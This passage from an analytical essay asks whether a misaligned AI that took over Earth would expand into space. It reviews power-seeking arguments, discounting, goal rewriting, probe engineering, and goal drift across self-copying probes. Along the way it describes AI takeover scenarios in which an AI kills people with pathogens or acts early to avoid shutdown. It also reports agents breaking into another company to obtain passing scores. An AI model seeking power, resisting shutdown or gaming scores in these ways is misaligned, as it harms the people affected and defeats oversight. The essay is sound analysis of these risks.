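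He also objects to using the number of states to predict what an agent will do. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as different ways of counting sheep, which the agent can enter but never leave. By Turner's method, most arrangements of rewards would now favour entering the network and staying there, so the danger would be easy to fix. Defenders of the theorem could reply that a sensible agent would regard all those states as much the same as being off. But then the number of states is a poor guide to what an agent will do, and the original result provides much weaker evidence of danger. The same objection applies to expansion into space. A galaxy can be in vastly more states than a planet, but this gives an agent no reason to go there unless it cares about the differences between those states or can use the galaxy for something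 else.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a more modest version of the thesis. He treats power as the ability to bring about a wider range of outcomes, and proves that agents with randomly chosen goals tend to prefer more of it. He also proves that no complete ranking of options by power can predict what such agents will choose. For example, suppose there are ten possible outcomes and an agent must choose between a veto and a boost. The veto rules out one outcome of its choice and leaves the other nine equally likely. The boost raises the chance of one outcome of its choice to 25 per cent and leaves the others at about 8 per cent each. An agent that would be happy with nine of the ten prefers the veto, which guarantees success, while an agent that wants only one prefers the boost, because the veto would give it only an 11 per cent chance.

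Tarsney thinks the thesis predicts behaviour better when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. Most agents would want such power, unless they could already expect to do very well without it or seeking it had very large downsides. A system that had already taken over Earth would face little opposition to expanding, so the downsides might well be small. Whether it could already expect to do very well without expanding depends on its goal.

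A system that aims to keep its options open can also have reason to wait, because in the absence of rivals, a galaxy it leaves alone today will almost certainly still be within reach in a million years. Thorstad cites a related argument by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow that disempowering people might close off options by leaving the system fewer agents to interact with.

### Limited and impatient goals

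Bostrom describes a system that wants only a few paperclips but never stops checking its count. His example assumes that the extra checking has no relevant downside and that the system has nothing better to do. Suppose the system puts the chance that it has miscounted at one in a billion. Nothing it does in space can then improve its chance of success by more than that. If it thinks there is a two-in-a-billion chance that launching probes would create a rival that destroyed its paperclips, it should stay on Earth. Bostrom notes that a dominant system might avoid some technologies if it was unsure of its own stability, much as a world government might avoid technologies that would help rebels.

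Any small aversion to leaving Earth would have the same effect on this system, but the aversion would have to cover whatever the system built as well as what it did directly. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, warns that a system averse to changing its own code might build a second agent to change it, and a system averse to space travel could similarly build an agent to travel for it. If the system had an open-ended goal, such as generating as much electricity as possible, the aversion would also have to be strong enough to outweigh the electricity it could generate from whole galaxies.

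A deadline in the system's goal would be a more dependable limit on how far it expands. At a tenth of the speed of light, a probe takes 42 years to reach Proxima Centauri, so a system whose goal covers only electricity generated in the next 20 years has no reason to send one, though it might still mine the asteroids.

Discounting gives later results less weight but does not rule them out. Bostrom points out that it applies to the resources future launches would use as well as to their benefits, so if a launch is worthwhile now, a similar launch in 100 million years will be too. Discounting can still make every launch not worthwhile, because the system uses the resources first and gets the benefit only after the journey. At 1 per cent a year, a benefit 42 years away keeps about two thirds of its value. At 10 per cent it keeps about 2 per cent, which might easily outweigh the resources used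 for a small probe that captured the energy of a star. Reinforcement learning can involve much steeper discounts. If the discount factor γ is 0.99 and each step lasts a day, the benefit shrinks to about 10⁻⁶⁷ of its original value, and no star would be worth the trip. However, a trained system may not adopt the discount rate its developers used in training.

### Systems that rewrite their goals or have none that last

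Some writers expect a superintelligence to lose interest in the outside world. Menezes (2016), in *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually*, describes a program that gets 100 points for solving a sliding-block puzzle and loses a point for each move. Menezes argues that if the program could also rewrite its scoring rule to make every position worth infinity, it would do so and then do nothing more, and that no human safeguard could stop a superintelligence from doing the same. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Noah Smith on AI existential risk* (2025), the economics writer Noah Smith similarly argues that a system that can make itself content has no need to consume the universe. He suggests giving AI this ability deliberately.

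The puzzle example is flawed because it compares a score under the old rule with a score under the new one. Under the old rule, a program that spends a move rewriting the rule and leaves the puzzle unsolved scores −1. A system that judges its options by its present goals would therefore refuse to rewrite them. Omohundro discusses the same issue in his talk, using the chess robot. The robot can raise the number in the register that counts its wins, which satisfies a goal of having a high number there but not a goal of winning games.

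Developers train systems on scores, and some of OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face attack broke into another company to get passing scores. Systems whose goal is a number in memory are therefore a real possibility, but they might not be inert. Such a system would have reason to protect that memory for as long as possible, which is the kind of local goal that, on Bostrom's argument, could lead to expansion. Only a system that had become indifferent to everything, as in Menezes's example, would have no reason to defend itself.

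Menezes also allows that a designed system might start an evolutionary process among machines before it rewrote its own goals. Selection would then favour the machines that were best at surviving and copying themselves, and these could spread from star to star without any plan to fill the galaxy.

An AI might also have no lasting goals to protect or rewrite. Thorstad notes that many arguments from instrumental convergence assume that artificial agents have goals and optimise for them, which may not be true. Adding one sentence to the instructions changed the behaviour of the agents in Vaid's experiments. Such agents could take part in an interstellar project if somebody kept telling them to, but they would be unlikely to continue it by themselves for centuries.

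### Why an AI could destroy humanity and never reach space

Even a system with strong reasons to expand could do so only if it survived the takeover. Killing everyone takes less ability than doing so and then keeping an industrial economy running. If AI masters intellectual work before manual work, a system might be able to design a lethal pathogen years before robots could maintain power stations and make computer chips. If the system released the pathogen at that stage, it would stop working soon after the last technicians died.

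A system that planned ahead would wait to kill people until it no longer needed them. Human extinction without expansion beyond Earth is therefore most likely if the system kills people by mistake, doesn't care what happens afterwards, or acts early because it expects people to shut it down.

Training could make such indifference more common. Developers have good reasons to reward systems for being modest, having little impact on the world and accepting shutdown. If this training partly worked, it might produce a system that was still dangerous but had little interest in its own survival. But if a system has taken over, its training has already failed in an important way, so it would be risky to assume that this part of it succeeded.

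A war between AI systems could also prevent expansion. Many AI systems perform better when they have longer to compute, but a fight between them might be over in milliseconds. Each side would have to rely on hasty judgements or on plans made in advance, and each would try to defeat the other's plans through deception and surprise. Systems that were superhuman when they had time to think might then blunder into destroying each other, along with the factories they needed. This is speculation, since nobody has seen such a war. Even if one happened, a surviving winner could still expand.

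### From factories on Earth to machines in space

In two well-known scenarios from 2025, the AI can survive without people because they helped build its robots. In one ending of *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, the United States and China keep racing each other and let their AI systems run robot factories in special economic zones. The AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030, when people have become an obstacle to further growth. By 2035, its robots have launched trillions of tons of planetary material to build satellites around the Sun.

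In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares imagine an AI that escapes from its developer and starts a pandemic. The survivors come to depend on AI for medicine and on robots to replace lost workers, and the AI then develops technology that makes people unnecessary. In both stories, the hard part is creating an industry that runs without people, and expansion into space follows from it.

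The pace is the most questionable assumption in *AI 2027*. MIRI points out that transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, which is a reason to expect very fast thinking, but mines, furnaces and rockets would not speed up in proportion. Rockets now put a few thousand tonnes into orbit each year, and launching trillions of tons within five years would require a rate on the order of a hundred million times higher. That is about 27 doublings, or one every four months from the end of 2026 to 2035. Self-copying machines might achieve this, especially if they took most of the material from small bodies with weak gravity, but no industry has grown that fast for that long.

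Industry in space has barely begun. In November 2025, the start-up Starcloud launched a satellite carrying a single Nvidia H100, a chip designed for data centres. Varda Space Industries has made drug crystals in small orbiting capsules and brought them back to Earth. All of this equipment, and the rockets that launched it, came from factories on Earth, and no machine has yet built a copy of itself from lunar or asteroid material. A system that took control today would have to develop that ability before it could expand beyond Earth, and until then it would need human workers or enough robots to replace them.

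## How far and how fast expansion could go

Once a system could build things in space, how far it spread would depend on its self-replicating probes, also called von Neumann probes. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) concluded that a civilisation starting with a single star would need only a few hours of the Sun's energy to send a probe to every galaxy within reach.

They aimed to show how puzzling it is that no aliens have come here, and they barely discuss misaligned AI. But the engineering would be much the same whoever was in charge. Olson (2017), in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, suggests that accidents with badly designed superintelligence might be among the largest phenomena anyone could observe in the universe.

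Armstrong and Sandberg use exploratory engineering, which means looking for designs that obey known physics and that future engineers could plausibly build. They assume that people will eventually be able to do under their own control whatever happens in nature, and that any task that can be done can be automated. Nobody has built any of the machinery, so the result is only as reliable as the calculation.

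### A 30-gram replicator

Armstrong and Sandberg distinguish the replicator, which makes the copies, from the probe, which is the replicator plus its rocket and other equipment. They take their upper bound for the replicator's mass, 500 tons, from a design that Robert Freitas published in 1980. Freitas assumed only modest advances in technology, and his replicator would need 500 years to copy itself.

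The paper's main case is a 30-gram replicator, and the argument for such a small mass is an analogy with living things. The smallest acorns weigh about a gram, and each can grow into a tree that makes more acorns. The replicator's instructions would add little weight, since DNA holds about 9 × 10²⁰ bits per gram. At that density, less than three grams could store all the data people had accumulated when the paper appeared.

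The analogy to an acorn is limited. An acorn grows in soil and air that suit it and builds only a tree, whereas the replicator would have to land on a bare asteroid and build mines, mirrors and eventually launchers for the next probes.

### Slowing down

A launcher at home can give the probe its speed, but the probe has to carry whatever it needs to stop. For a rocket, the relation is

Δv = c × tanh[(u/c) × ln(m₀/m₁)]

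Here Δv is the speed the rocket can lose, c is the speed of light, u is the effective speed of the exhaust, m₀ is the mass at the start of braking and m₁ is the mass left at the end. The mass ratio grows exponentially with the speed. To stop a 30-gram replicator travelling at half the speed of light, a fission rocket has to weigh about 31 tonnes; at 80 per cent, it has to weigh 32 million tonnes. Armstrong and Sandberg therefore match each type of rocket to a feasible speed: fission at 50 per cent of the speed of light, fusion at 80 per cent, and antimatter at 99 per cent.

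Because the fuel needed grows exponentially, the probe's mass also depends heavily on the rocket's efficiency. They assume that the fission rocket gets 90 per cent of the theoretical maximum from its fuel, and they admit that this may be their least conservative assumption. If the rocket were half as efficient, the probe would weigh about 9,600 tonnes instead of 31. But they leave out magnetic sails, which would brake against the target galaxy's magnetic field and need far less fuel. If the sails worked, the rocket's efficiency would hardly matter.

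### Dust

At 99 per cent of the speed of light, a speck of dust weighing about a billionth of a gram hits with the energy of a grenade. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a probe can survive and repair anything less. The number of probes they need to launch for one to arrive is

R = exp(dAρ)

where d is the distance, A is the area of the probe's front and ρ is the number of dangerous specks per unit of volume. For the farthest galaxies R is about 31, so they send 40 probes to each. Slower probes hit the dust with less energy and don't go as far, and for those they send two.

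They warn that with ten times as much large dust, even leaving the Local Group (the Milky Way and the 54 other galaxies that gravity binds to it) would become problematic. But by their own formula, reaching a galaxy a billion light-years away, well outside the Local Group, would then take only about 14 probes, though the farthest galaxies would each need hundreds of trillions.

The assumed area is a bigger problem. Armstrong and Sandberg take A to be one square centimetre, arguing that the probe could fold up tightly while it coasts. At the density of water, the 5-kilogram antimatter probe would then be a rod 50 metres long, which is odd but conceivable. The 15-tonne fusion probe would be 150 kilometres long. A probe of a more normal shape would need a shield. The paper mentions some possible designs but doesn't include a shield in the calculation.

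Dust is much thicker inside the Milky Way than between galaxies, so it may be impossible to launch probes directly from the Sun. The first probes would then have to travel to staging points some 10,000 light-years away and build launchers there.

### Taking Mercury apart

The energy for the launches would come from a Dyson swarm, a large set of collectors orbiting a star to capture most of its energy. The physicist Freeman Dyson proposed the idea in 1960. In Armstrong and Sandberg's version, thin mirrors focus sunlight on heat engines or solar cells. Half of Mercury's mass would be enough to surround the Sun at Mercury's distance with a layer averaging 3.9 kilograms per square metre, about the same as a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick.

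Lifting a planet's worth of rock into space takes an enormous amount of energy, but each new solar collector supplies more of it. A square kilometre of collectors near Mercury receives about 9 gigawatts of sunlight. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a third of this reaches the mines as usable power and that a tenth of that power lifts material off the planet, at about 9 megajoules per kilogram. They allow five years for turning rock into working collectors. In that time, about 5 million tonnes would be lifted. If half of that is suitable, it would make about 670 square kilometres of new collectors.

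The area grows by a factor of several hundred about every five years. Six rounds would turn one square kilometre into more than enough to surround the Sun. In the more detailed simulation, Mercury is gone after 31 years and 85 days, and most of it goes in the last four years.

The 31-year estimate could be badly wrong without changing the conclusion much. If each square kilometre produced only a hundredth as much, the work would take a little over a century. But the simulation tracks only energy and material, and it relies on an assumption of full automation. For that assumption to hold, the diggers, refineries and launchers would have to multiply as fast as the collectors, with nobody there to fix them.

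The collectors would be closer to the Sun than Earth is, so a complete swarm would leave Earth in the dark unless the system deliberately let some light through.

### Where the six hours come from

Armstrong and Sandberg would send probes to every reachable galaxy at once, rather than from one galaxy to the next. The probes would be launched by electromagnetic guns or lasers that put half of their energy into the probes.

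| Rocket for braking | Launch speed | Launch mass | Greatest distance (light-years) | Galaxies reached | Total energy of the probes | Time to collect the energy | Same, with a 500-ton replicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% of light speed | 35 tonnes | 4.0 billion | 1.16 × 10⁸ | 1.13 × 10²⁹ J | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 80% of light speed | 15 tonnes | 7.6 billion | 7.62 × 10⁸ | 1.37 × 10³⁰ J | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
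| Antimatter | 99% of light speed | 5 kg | 13.3 billion | 4.13 × 10⁹ | 5.27 × 10²⁹ J | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

The six hours in the title come from the fusion row, which needs the most energy. A 15-tonne probe at 80 per cent of the speed of light has a kinetic energy of 9 × 10²⁰ joules. Sending two probes to each of 762 million galaxies takes 1.52 billion probes, with a total kinetic energy of 1.37 × 10³⁰ joules. The Sun gives off that much energy in an hour. Collecting it takes six hours because the swarm converts only a third of the sunlight and the launcher loses half of that.

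The six hours therefore describe an amount of energy, not a realistic schedule. Launching everything in that time would require firing about 70,000 probes a second. The probes would then take millions of years to reach the nearest large galaxies and billions to reach most of the others.

The last column shows that the acorn analogy matters little. If the replicator weighed 500 tons, collecting the energy would take thousands of years instead of hours, which is still very short compared with the journeys.

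### Automation and endurance

Unlike the other assumptions, full automation is one the result fails completely without. If machines can't make complete copies of themselves without human help, they can't build the swarm or a second generation of probes.

Armstrong and Sandberg expected people to develop both self-replicating machines and artificial intelligence within the next few millennia. The misaligned-AI scenario assumes that the AI already exists, so only the self-replicating machines would still need to be developed. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, describes self-replication as a near-term capability and the Moon as an ideal base for manufacturing, and argues that a probe could feasibly build nuclear reactors from lunar material. These arguments come from design studies, and a design can look complete while still lacking a part that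 only a factory on Earth can make.

The probe must also still work when it arrives. Armstrong and Sandberg reason that if its contents can stay inert on the way to another star, they can probably stay inert on the way to another galaxy, since the only difference is that the trip takes longer. That is a large extrapolation, because no spacecraft has yet worked for a century, and a fusion probe sent to a galaxy 5 billion light-years away would have to start up after more than 6 billion years.

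### Why the expansion of space sets a limit

Even a perfect probe could not go everywhere, because the space between groups of galaxies grows while the probe travels. Gravity prevents this growth within each group. To leave out the growth, cosmologists often use comoving distance, which counts a galaxy as being as far away as it is today. The distances in the table above are comoving.

In the standard model of cosmology, these gaps will eventually double every 12 billion years. Suppose they already did. In its first 12 billion years, a beam of light would cover about 8.7 billion light-years of comoving distance. In the next 12 billion the gaps would be twice as wide, so it would get past only half as many galaxies, then half as many again. The sum is

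8.7 + 4.3 + 2.2 + … ≈ 17.3 billion light-years

and the light never gets beyond it, however long it travels. Ord's figure for the affectable universe is slightly lower, at 16.5 billion light-years, because the expansion hasn't yet settled into this steady doubling.

A probe that maintains a constant fraction of the speed of light can travel that same fraction of the distance light could. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so a probe at a tenth of the speed of light could reach only a thousandth of the matter that light could. A probe starting from Earth's position needs about 0.2 per cent of the speed of light to escape the Milky Way, and slower probes might never leave it.

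The limit shrinks slowly. According to Ord, each year of delay puts about three more galaxies out of reach forever, roughly one part in 5 billion of the total. Waiting a million years would lose 0.02 per cent, and waiting a billion would lose about 20 per cent. After 150 billion years, only the Local Group would still be within reach. A system trying to reach as many galaxies as possible could therefore spend thousands of years improving its probes if doing so even slightly raised their speed or chance of arriving.

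How far probes could spread depends on dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion. Physicists describe it by w, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density, which is exactly −1 in the standard model. The measurements Ord used put w within about 10 per cent of that value. For any w between −1 and −1/3, the universe's expansion would keep accelerating and probes could reach only a finite number of galaxies. If w were above −1/3, they could in principle reach any number of galaxies, although most of the matter might have decayed before they arrived. If w were below −1, the universe's expansion would eventually tear apart galaxies, planets and atoms, leaving much less time for anything to spread.

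### Coasting or hopping

Ord's rule gives a range of about 8.2 billion light-years at half the speed of light, but the fission probes in the table reach only 4.0 billion because they coast. As space expands, a coasting object slows down relative to the galaxies it passes, which at this speed cuts its range by about half.

A probe could avoid this by stopping in galaxies along the way and setting off again at full speed. Armstrong and Sandberg reject that approach because a zigzag course takes longer than a straight one. Olson estimated the extra distance using the positions of 44,215 simulated galaxies within 500 million light-years of a starting point. With no jump longer than 60 million light-years, the shortest route was on average only 1.1 per cent longer than a straight line. Stopping to build new probes would add little time, since even the shorter crossings take millions of years.

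Hopping therefore looks better than coasting for all but the fastest probes. At half the speed of light, hopping doubles the range, which brings about eight times as many galaxies within reach. Each leg is also far shorter, so each probe doesn't have to last as long. But the probes have to copy themselves many more times. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan needs about two rounds of copying to reach any star, whereas reaching 8 billion light-years in jumps of 60 million light-years would take more than 130. The system's goals could change in any of those rounds.

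Ord also counts more galaxies than Armstrong and Sandberg do. They estimate that the observable universe has 170 billion bright galaxies, while he estimates 400 billion of all kinds. The numbers in the table could be too low by a factor of two or more for that reason alone.

### Crossing one galaxy

Within a galaxy the expansion of space has no effect, and the distances are short enough for the stops to matter. Suppose that each probe travels a distance d at speed v, then spends a time T building and launching the next generation. It advances by d in every period of d/v + T, so the edge of the settled region, or front, moves at

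front speed = d / (d/v + T)

A 10-light-year trip at a tenth of the speed of light takes 100 years. If rebuilding after each trip takes another 100 years, the front advances 10 light-years every 200 years, or at 5% of the speed of light. At that rate, it would cross the Milky Way's 100,000 light-years in 2 million years.

| Hop (light-years) | Probe speed | Rebuilding time | Front speed | Time to cross the galaxy |
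|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1c | 100 years | 0.05c | 2 million years |
| 10 | 0.5c | 100 years | 0.083c | 1.2 million years |
| 10 | 0.1c | 1,000 years | 0.009c | 11 million years |
| 100 | 0.1c | 1,000 years | 0.05c | 2 million years |
| 100 | 0.01c | 1,000 years | 0.009c | 11 million years |

In this example, making the probes five times faster less than doubles the speed of the front, because rebuilding then takes up most of the time. Longer hops speed up the front more when rebuilding is slow.

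The last row uses figures from *Galactic exploration by directed self-replicating probes* (Barlow 2012), which rounds the answer to 10 million years. Unlike a 30-gram seed, Barlow's probe is a collection of robots and assembly machines that weighs about 10 million tonnes with its fuel. The design is based on Freitas's work, and the probe builds a large factory at each stop. Barlow contrasts it with the probes in a 2007 study by Bjørk, which do not copy themselves. Those probes flew ten times faster but still needed around 100 million years to explore the galaxy.

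*The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect* (Carroll-Nellenback, Frank and colleagues, 2020) derives a more careful version of the formula by averaging over targets at random distances within a probe's maximum range, since stars are not all spaced at exactly that range. In the first example, this lowers the front speed from 0.05c to about 0.042c and raises the crossing time to 2.4 million years.

They also allow that many stars may have nothing a probe can use. If the stars stood still, a front with too few suitable targets in range would stall. Their figures imply that near the Sun, with a range of 10 light-years, the front moves freely only if at least 38 per cent of systems are suitable. With a range of 20 light-years, about 5 per cent would be enough.

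Stars move, typically at around 30 kilometres per second relative to one another, and carry settled systems with them until new targets come within range. Because the fastest stars carry settlement ahead of the rest, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues calculate an upper limit of about 300 million years for crossing the galaxy, even with slow, short-range probes. That is less than a thirtieth of the Milky Way's age.

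### Slower estimates and objections

In some published models, expansion is much slower. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues describe a 1978 simulation by Jones in which only well-populated systems sent out ships. The settlement front moved at 6 per cent of the ships' speed, so ships travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would take about 17 million years to cross the galaxy. In 1981, Newman and Sagan argued that a long-lived civilisation would have very low population growth, and that settling the galaxy could then take as long as the galaxy has existed, or longer.

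In these models, settlers leave because of population growth. Ellery objects that probes need no such motive and could launch the next generation as soon as they had the materials. The objection is a good one for a misaligned AI, which would expand to pursue its objective and could build probes without waiting for a population to grow.

Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues argue that it is a mistake to explain a halt in expansion by supposing that every settlement permanently loses interest. This argument is weaker for copies of a single AI, because if one had a reason to stop, the others might well have the same reason.

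Ellery also gives astronomical evidence that probes would find materials. Planets can form around stars with as little as a tenth of the Sun's share of heavy elements, and most stars in the Milky Way's disc have at least that much. Astronomers have detected the remains of rocky bodies falling onto white dwarfs, the dense cores of dead stars, and the main ingredients of these remains resemble those of asteroids in our solar system. A machine that needs only rock and energy should therefore have far more places it could use than settlers who need a habitable planet.

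A galaxy that probes have crossed may still be partly empty. In the model of Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues, settlements die out after a time L and send out a successful probe once in every period P. The share of suitable systems occupied in the long run is then

X = 1 − P/L

If settlements last 4,000 years and each founds a new one every 1,000 years, three quarters of the systems are occupied at any time. If settlements die out before founding another, the expansion fails. Self-repairing machines might last far longer than a civilisation, but nobody knows how long an unattended industry would keep running.

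The best-known objection to the probes is that they would be too dangerous to build. Sagan and Newman argued in 1983 that they would multiply out of control, consume the galaxy and finally eat one another. Ellery replies that designers could limit the number of generations, much as human cells can divide only a certain number of times, and could use error-correcting codes to prevent mutations. The prospect of probes consuming the galaxy might not deter a misaligned AI, since it could want to turn the galaxy into machines. It would still have reason to worry that its probes might turn on one another, or on it.

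## Whether the same goals would hold across light-years

Probes that hopped between galaxies at half the speed of light would go through more than 130 rounds of copying before they reached the edge of their range. If every copy kept the objective exactly, a single flawed objective from Earth would spread to billions of galaxies. If copying altered the objective, the probes would end up with many different flawed objectives, some perhaps harmless and others worse than the original. Nobody has sent a self-copying machine to another star, so the evidence comes from computing practice, analogies with living cells and mathematical models.

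### Copying without errors

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and lock-in*, argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities) would make extreme lock-in feasible. AGI could perfectly preserve detailed specifications of many different values, and institutions built on it could pursue those values competently for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. Human institutions change partly because their members die and the next generation reads the founders' words differently. Software need not die, so an institution could store the minds that understood its goals along with the text. On this view, only a catastrophe that struck everywhere or deliberate action by intelligent beings could interrupt such an institution.

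Digital storage helps because a bit is either 0 or 1, so a machine can restore a slightly faded one exactly. Redundancy can correct bits that flip. Suppose the objective fills a file of a billion bits, and each round of copying has a one-in-a-billion chance of flipping any given bit. If a probe carries three copies of the file and takes a majority vote on each bit, the vote is wrong only when at least two of the three have flipped. Two can flip in three ways, so the chance is about 3 × (10⁻⁹)² per bit. With five copies, at least three have to flip, which can happen in ten ways, so the chance is about 10 × (10⁻⁹)³.

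| Copies of the file | Chance of getting one bit wrong | Expected wrong bits after 130 rounds | Expected wrong bits in 100 billion replications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁹ | 130 | 100 billion |
| 3 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.0000004 | 300 |
| 5 | 10⁻²⁶ | about 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.000001 |

A hundred billion replications would be roughly enough to put a probe at every star in the Milky Way. A dormant probe can't correct errors during its journey by majority vote among its copies of the file, but carrying more copies would make up for that. Even if 1 per cent of all bits flipped during a crossing, a vote among 21 copies on arrival would leave an expected 0.00000003 wrong bits in the whole file.

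The arithmetic assumes that errors affect each copy independently. A fault in the voting circuit could corrupt the result however many copies there were. If such a fault had a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring in each replication, about 100 probes in the galaxy would have it. An institution on one planet could catch these faults by comparing its machines every day. A comparison between stars would take years, so each probe would have to be able to check itself.

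In today's trained systems, any goals are spread through the same billions of numbers as everything else the system has learned, so a system may not be able to save its goals in a separate file. Saving all the numbers would preserve the system as it was at launch, but the numbers would change if it kept learning after it arrived. To guard against this, it could keep an unaltered copy of the original and run it at intervals to evaluate the working version.

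### Machines that wear out

Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, points out that each probe uses its own tools to make the next probe's tools, so small inaccuracies in cutting, welding and weighing can build up even if the probes' files are copied perfectly. When these errors grow out of control, the result is called an error catastrophe. Biologists first studied it in ribosomes, the parts of a cell that make proteins and themselves contain protein.

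In Kowald's toy model, a probe of generation n works at a fraction S of the original quality, and takes a time T to build its successor:

S = qⁿ and T = k / (S − S_d)

Here q is the share of quality that survives each generation of copying, S_d is the quality below which copying fails, and k sets the overall pace. Kowald supposes that each generation loses 5 per cent of the previous one's quality and that copying fails at 10 per cent of the original quality, so it fails after 45 generations. If stars are 5 light-years apart and probes fly at 1 per cent of the speed of light, the first 100 light-years take 29,000 years, the next 100 take 114,000, and the front never gets past 225 light-years.

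The losses in this model multiply because nothing repairs them. Suppose instead that each generation adds defects worth 5 percentage points of quality, but removes half of the defects it inherited by checking its tools against a fixed standard, such as the wavelength of a particular kind of light. The total loss then levels off at 10 points. Ellery expects measurement and calibration to limit defects in this way. Kowald accepts that a probe could in principle avoid the catastrophe, as living cells do, but thinks nobody would want to build one. Designers who lived for a few thousand years at most would choose faster, less accurate copying, because they would never see the results from distant stars.

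A misaligned AI might have no such lifespan, so Kowald's argument hardly applies to it unless its goals have a deadline or a steep discount on future outcomes. Worn tools would also stop the expansion without changing the probes' goals.

### Mutants and predators

Errors in the software could change what the probes do. Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, argues that dangerous mutations would be very rare. A human body goes through about 10,000 trillion cell divisions in a lifetime, 100,000 times the number of replications needed to explore the galaxy, and many people never get cancer. Engineers could do better than evolution, for instance by making each new probe compute a checksum, a number calculated from all its software, and shut down if the number is wrong. The comparison with cancer assumes that a probe is no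 more likely than a cell to go dangerously wrong each time it copies itself, and nobody knows whether that is true.

Suppose a mutant did appear that no longer recognised the original probes as its own kind and took them apart for their materials. Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, modelled this on a network of 500 stars, using the Lotka–Volterra equations that ecologists apply to predators and prey. Leaving out travel between stars, the equations are

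dR/dt = bR(1 − R/K) − dRP

dP/dt = eRP − mP

In Forgan's model, predator probes multiply by eating the original probes at rate e and die at rate m. The number of predators at a star holds steady when the star has m/e originals. With the values Forgan used, that is about 1,000 originals, a twentieth of what the star could support. In the full network of stars, the populations sometimes settled down and sometimes kept oscillating, but large numbers of originals survived.

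Forgan's predators starve if they run out of prey. Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, consider this unrealistic, since a mutant would probably still be able to mine asteroids as its ancestors did. Their version is

dx/dt = αx − βxy − Bx

dy/dt = δxy − γy + Ay + Bx

Now x is the number of originals and y the number of predators. The originals grow at rate α, lose members to predators at rate β and mutate into predators at rate B. The predators gain from eating originals at rate δ, die at rate γ and grow by mining at rate A. If A is greater than γ, the predators multiply even without eating originals. Once y exceeds (α − B)/β, the originals start to decline, and they never recover because y keeps growing. The predators replace them and spread about as fast as the originals would have. A single mutation is enough, since the result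 holds even if B is zero afterwards.

These equations leave out geography and assume the originals lose more than they gain from every encounter. Wiley argues that geography would protect many originals. They fly outwards at top speed, and predators that start later and stop just as often to copy themselves can't catch the front. The predators could cut off only the region behind the place where they first appeared, unless mutants arose on every side. In a finite galaxy, perfectly lethal predators would eventually destroy defenceless originals, but until then the originals would probably last longest at the front while mutants took over the older settlements behind it.

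Chen and colleagues advise against programming probes to stop foraging when they can no longer recognise the originals. A mutation that affected both abilities might produce predators that ate only originals, and the total number of probes would then stop growing exponentially. This advice makes sense if the goal is to have as many probes as possible, of any kind. A system that wanted its own objective to survive would have more reason to accept the risk.

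All of these models include the number of machines but not their goals. A predator might keep the original goals except for which machines it regarded as its own, in which case anyone the original machines would have harmed would be no better off.

### Successors that are not copies

Deliberate redesign is harder to guard against than copying errors, because a checksum can't show whether an intentional change preserves the original goals. A probe that reached an unusual star, or worked out a better engine on the way, would have reason to change its design when it built the next probe. It would then face the same problem its makers did, of building a new system that shares its goals. Goertzel (2024), in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, describes the challenge as designing a system that can upgrade itself in ways its earlier versions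 would not have foreseen, while preserving certain critical features.

A misaligned AI would have some advantages over its makers in passing on its goals. It could inspect its own workings in detail, test a successor for centuries and use an exact copy whenever it was unsure. Since a delay of a few thousand years would put hardly any galaxies out of reach, it could finish most of its research before the first launch and then forbid any redesign. But its goals would have come from a process that had gone wrong, and it might not know exactly what they were, so a successor built to match its best description of them could end up with different goals.

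Exact copies can behave differently in different places, as the agents in Vaid's experiments did when their instructions or their teammates' work differed. This need not mean that their goals differ, since two copies with the same goal of obtaining electricity would build different equipment around a dim red star than around the Sun. But if a system's goals depended on its surroundings, copies at distant stars could develop different goals without any copying error.

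Copying alone can cause a conflict when an objective refers to "me" or "here". Suppose a system's goal is to make the number in its own memory as high as possible, and it sends out a perfect copy. The copy's goal is to raise the number in the copy's memory, so the two are rivals for the same resources even though their files are identical. The original could avoid this by rewriting the objective so that every probe served one particular memory on Earth, but the probes would then no longer be exact copies, and the original would again face the problem of building a successor it could trust.

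### Competition for the frontier

Even a rare variant could matter if it spread faster than the rest. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) argues that selection would eventually determine how colonists behave at the frontier, because only those with the fastest sustainable strategies would stay near it. If most probes advanced at 5 per cent of the speed of light and a variant advanced at 5.5 per cent, the variant would be 5,000 light-years ahead after a million years and would reach every new star first. Probes that stopped to pursue the original objective would fall behind probes that used all their resources for the next launch. Over enough generations, the machines at the frontier might do little except spread.

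The argument requires colonists to differ in ways they pass on to their descendants, and it assumes that nobody can enforce property rights over unsettled stars. In later work, Hanson (2008) makes the outcome depend on how strongly the descendants coordinate during a crucial era. A single AI that copied itself faithfully would have that coordination from the start. It could also tell every probe to launch the next generation first and pursue the objective afterwards. Since the launches would use only a small part of a star's resources, a mutated probe that abandoned the objective would gain very little speed.

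Whether goals hold also depends on the length of each hop. *Space races* (Sandberg, 2018) contrasts Hanson's model, in which short hops give selection many generations to act on, with long-range launches that need only a few. A system that gave enough priority to keeping its objective intact might therefore launch probes directly at every galaxy, as Armstrong and Sandberg propose, even though coasting probes could reach fewer galaxies.

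### How far a correction could reach

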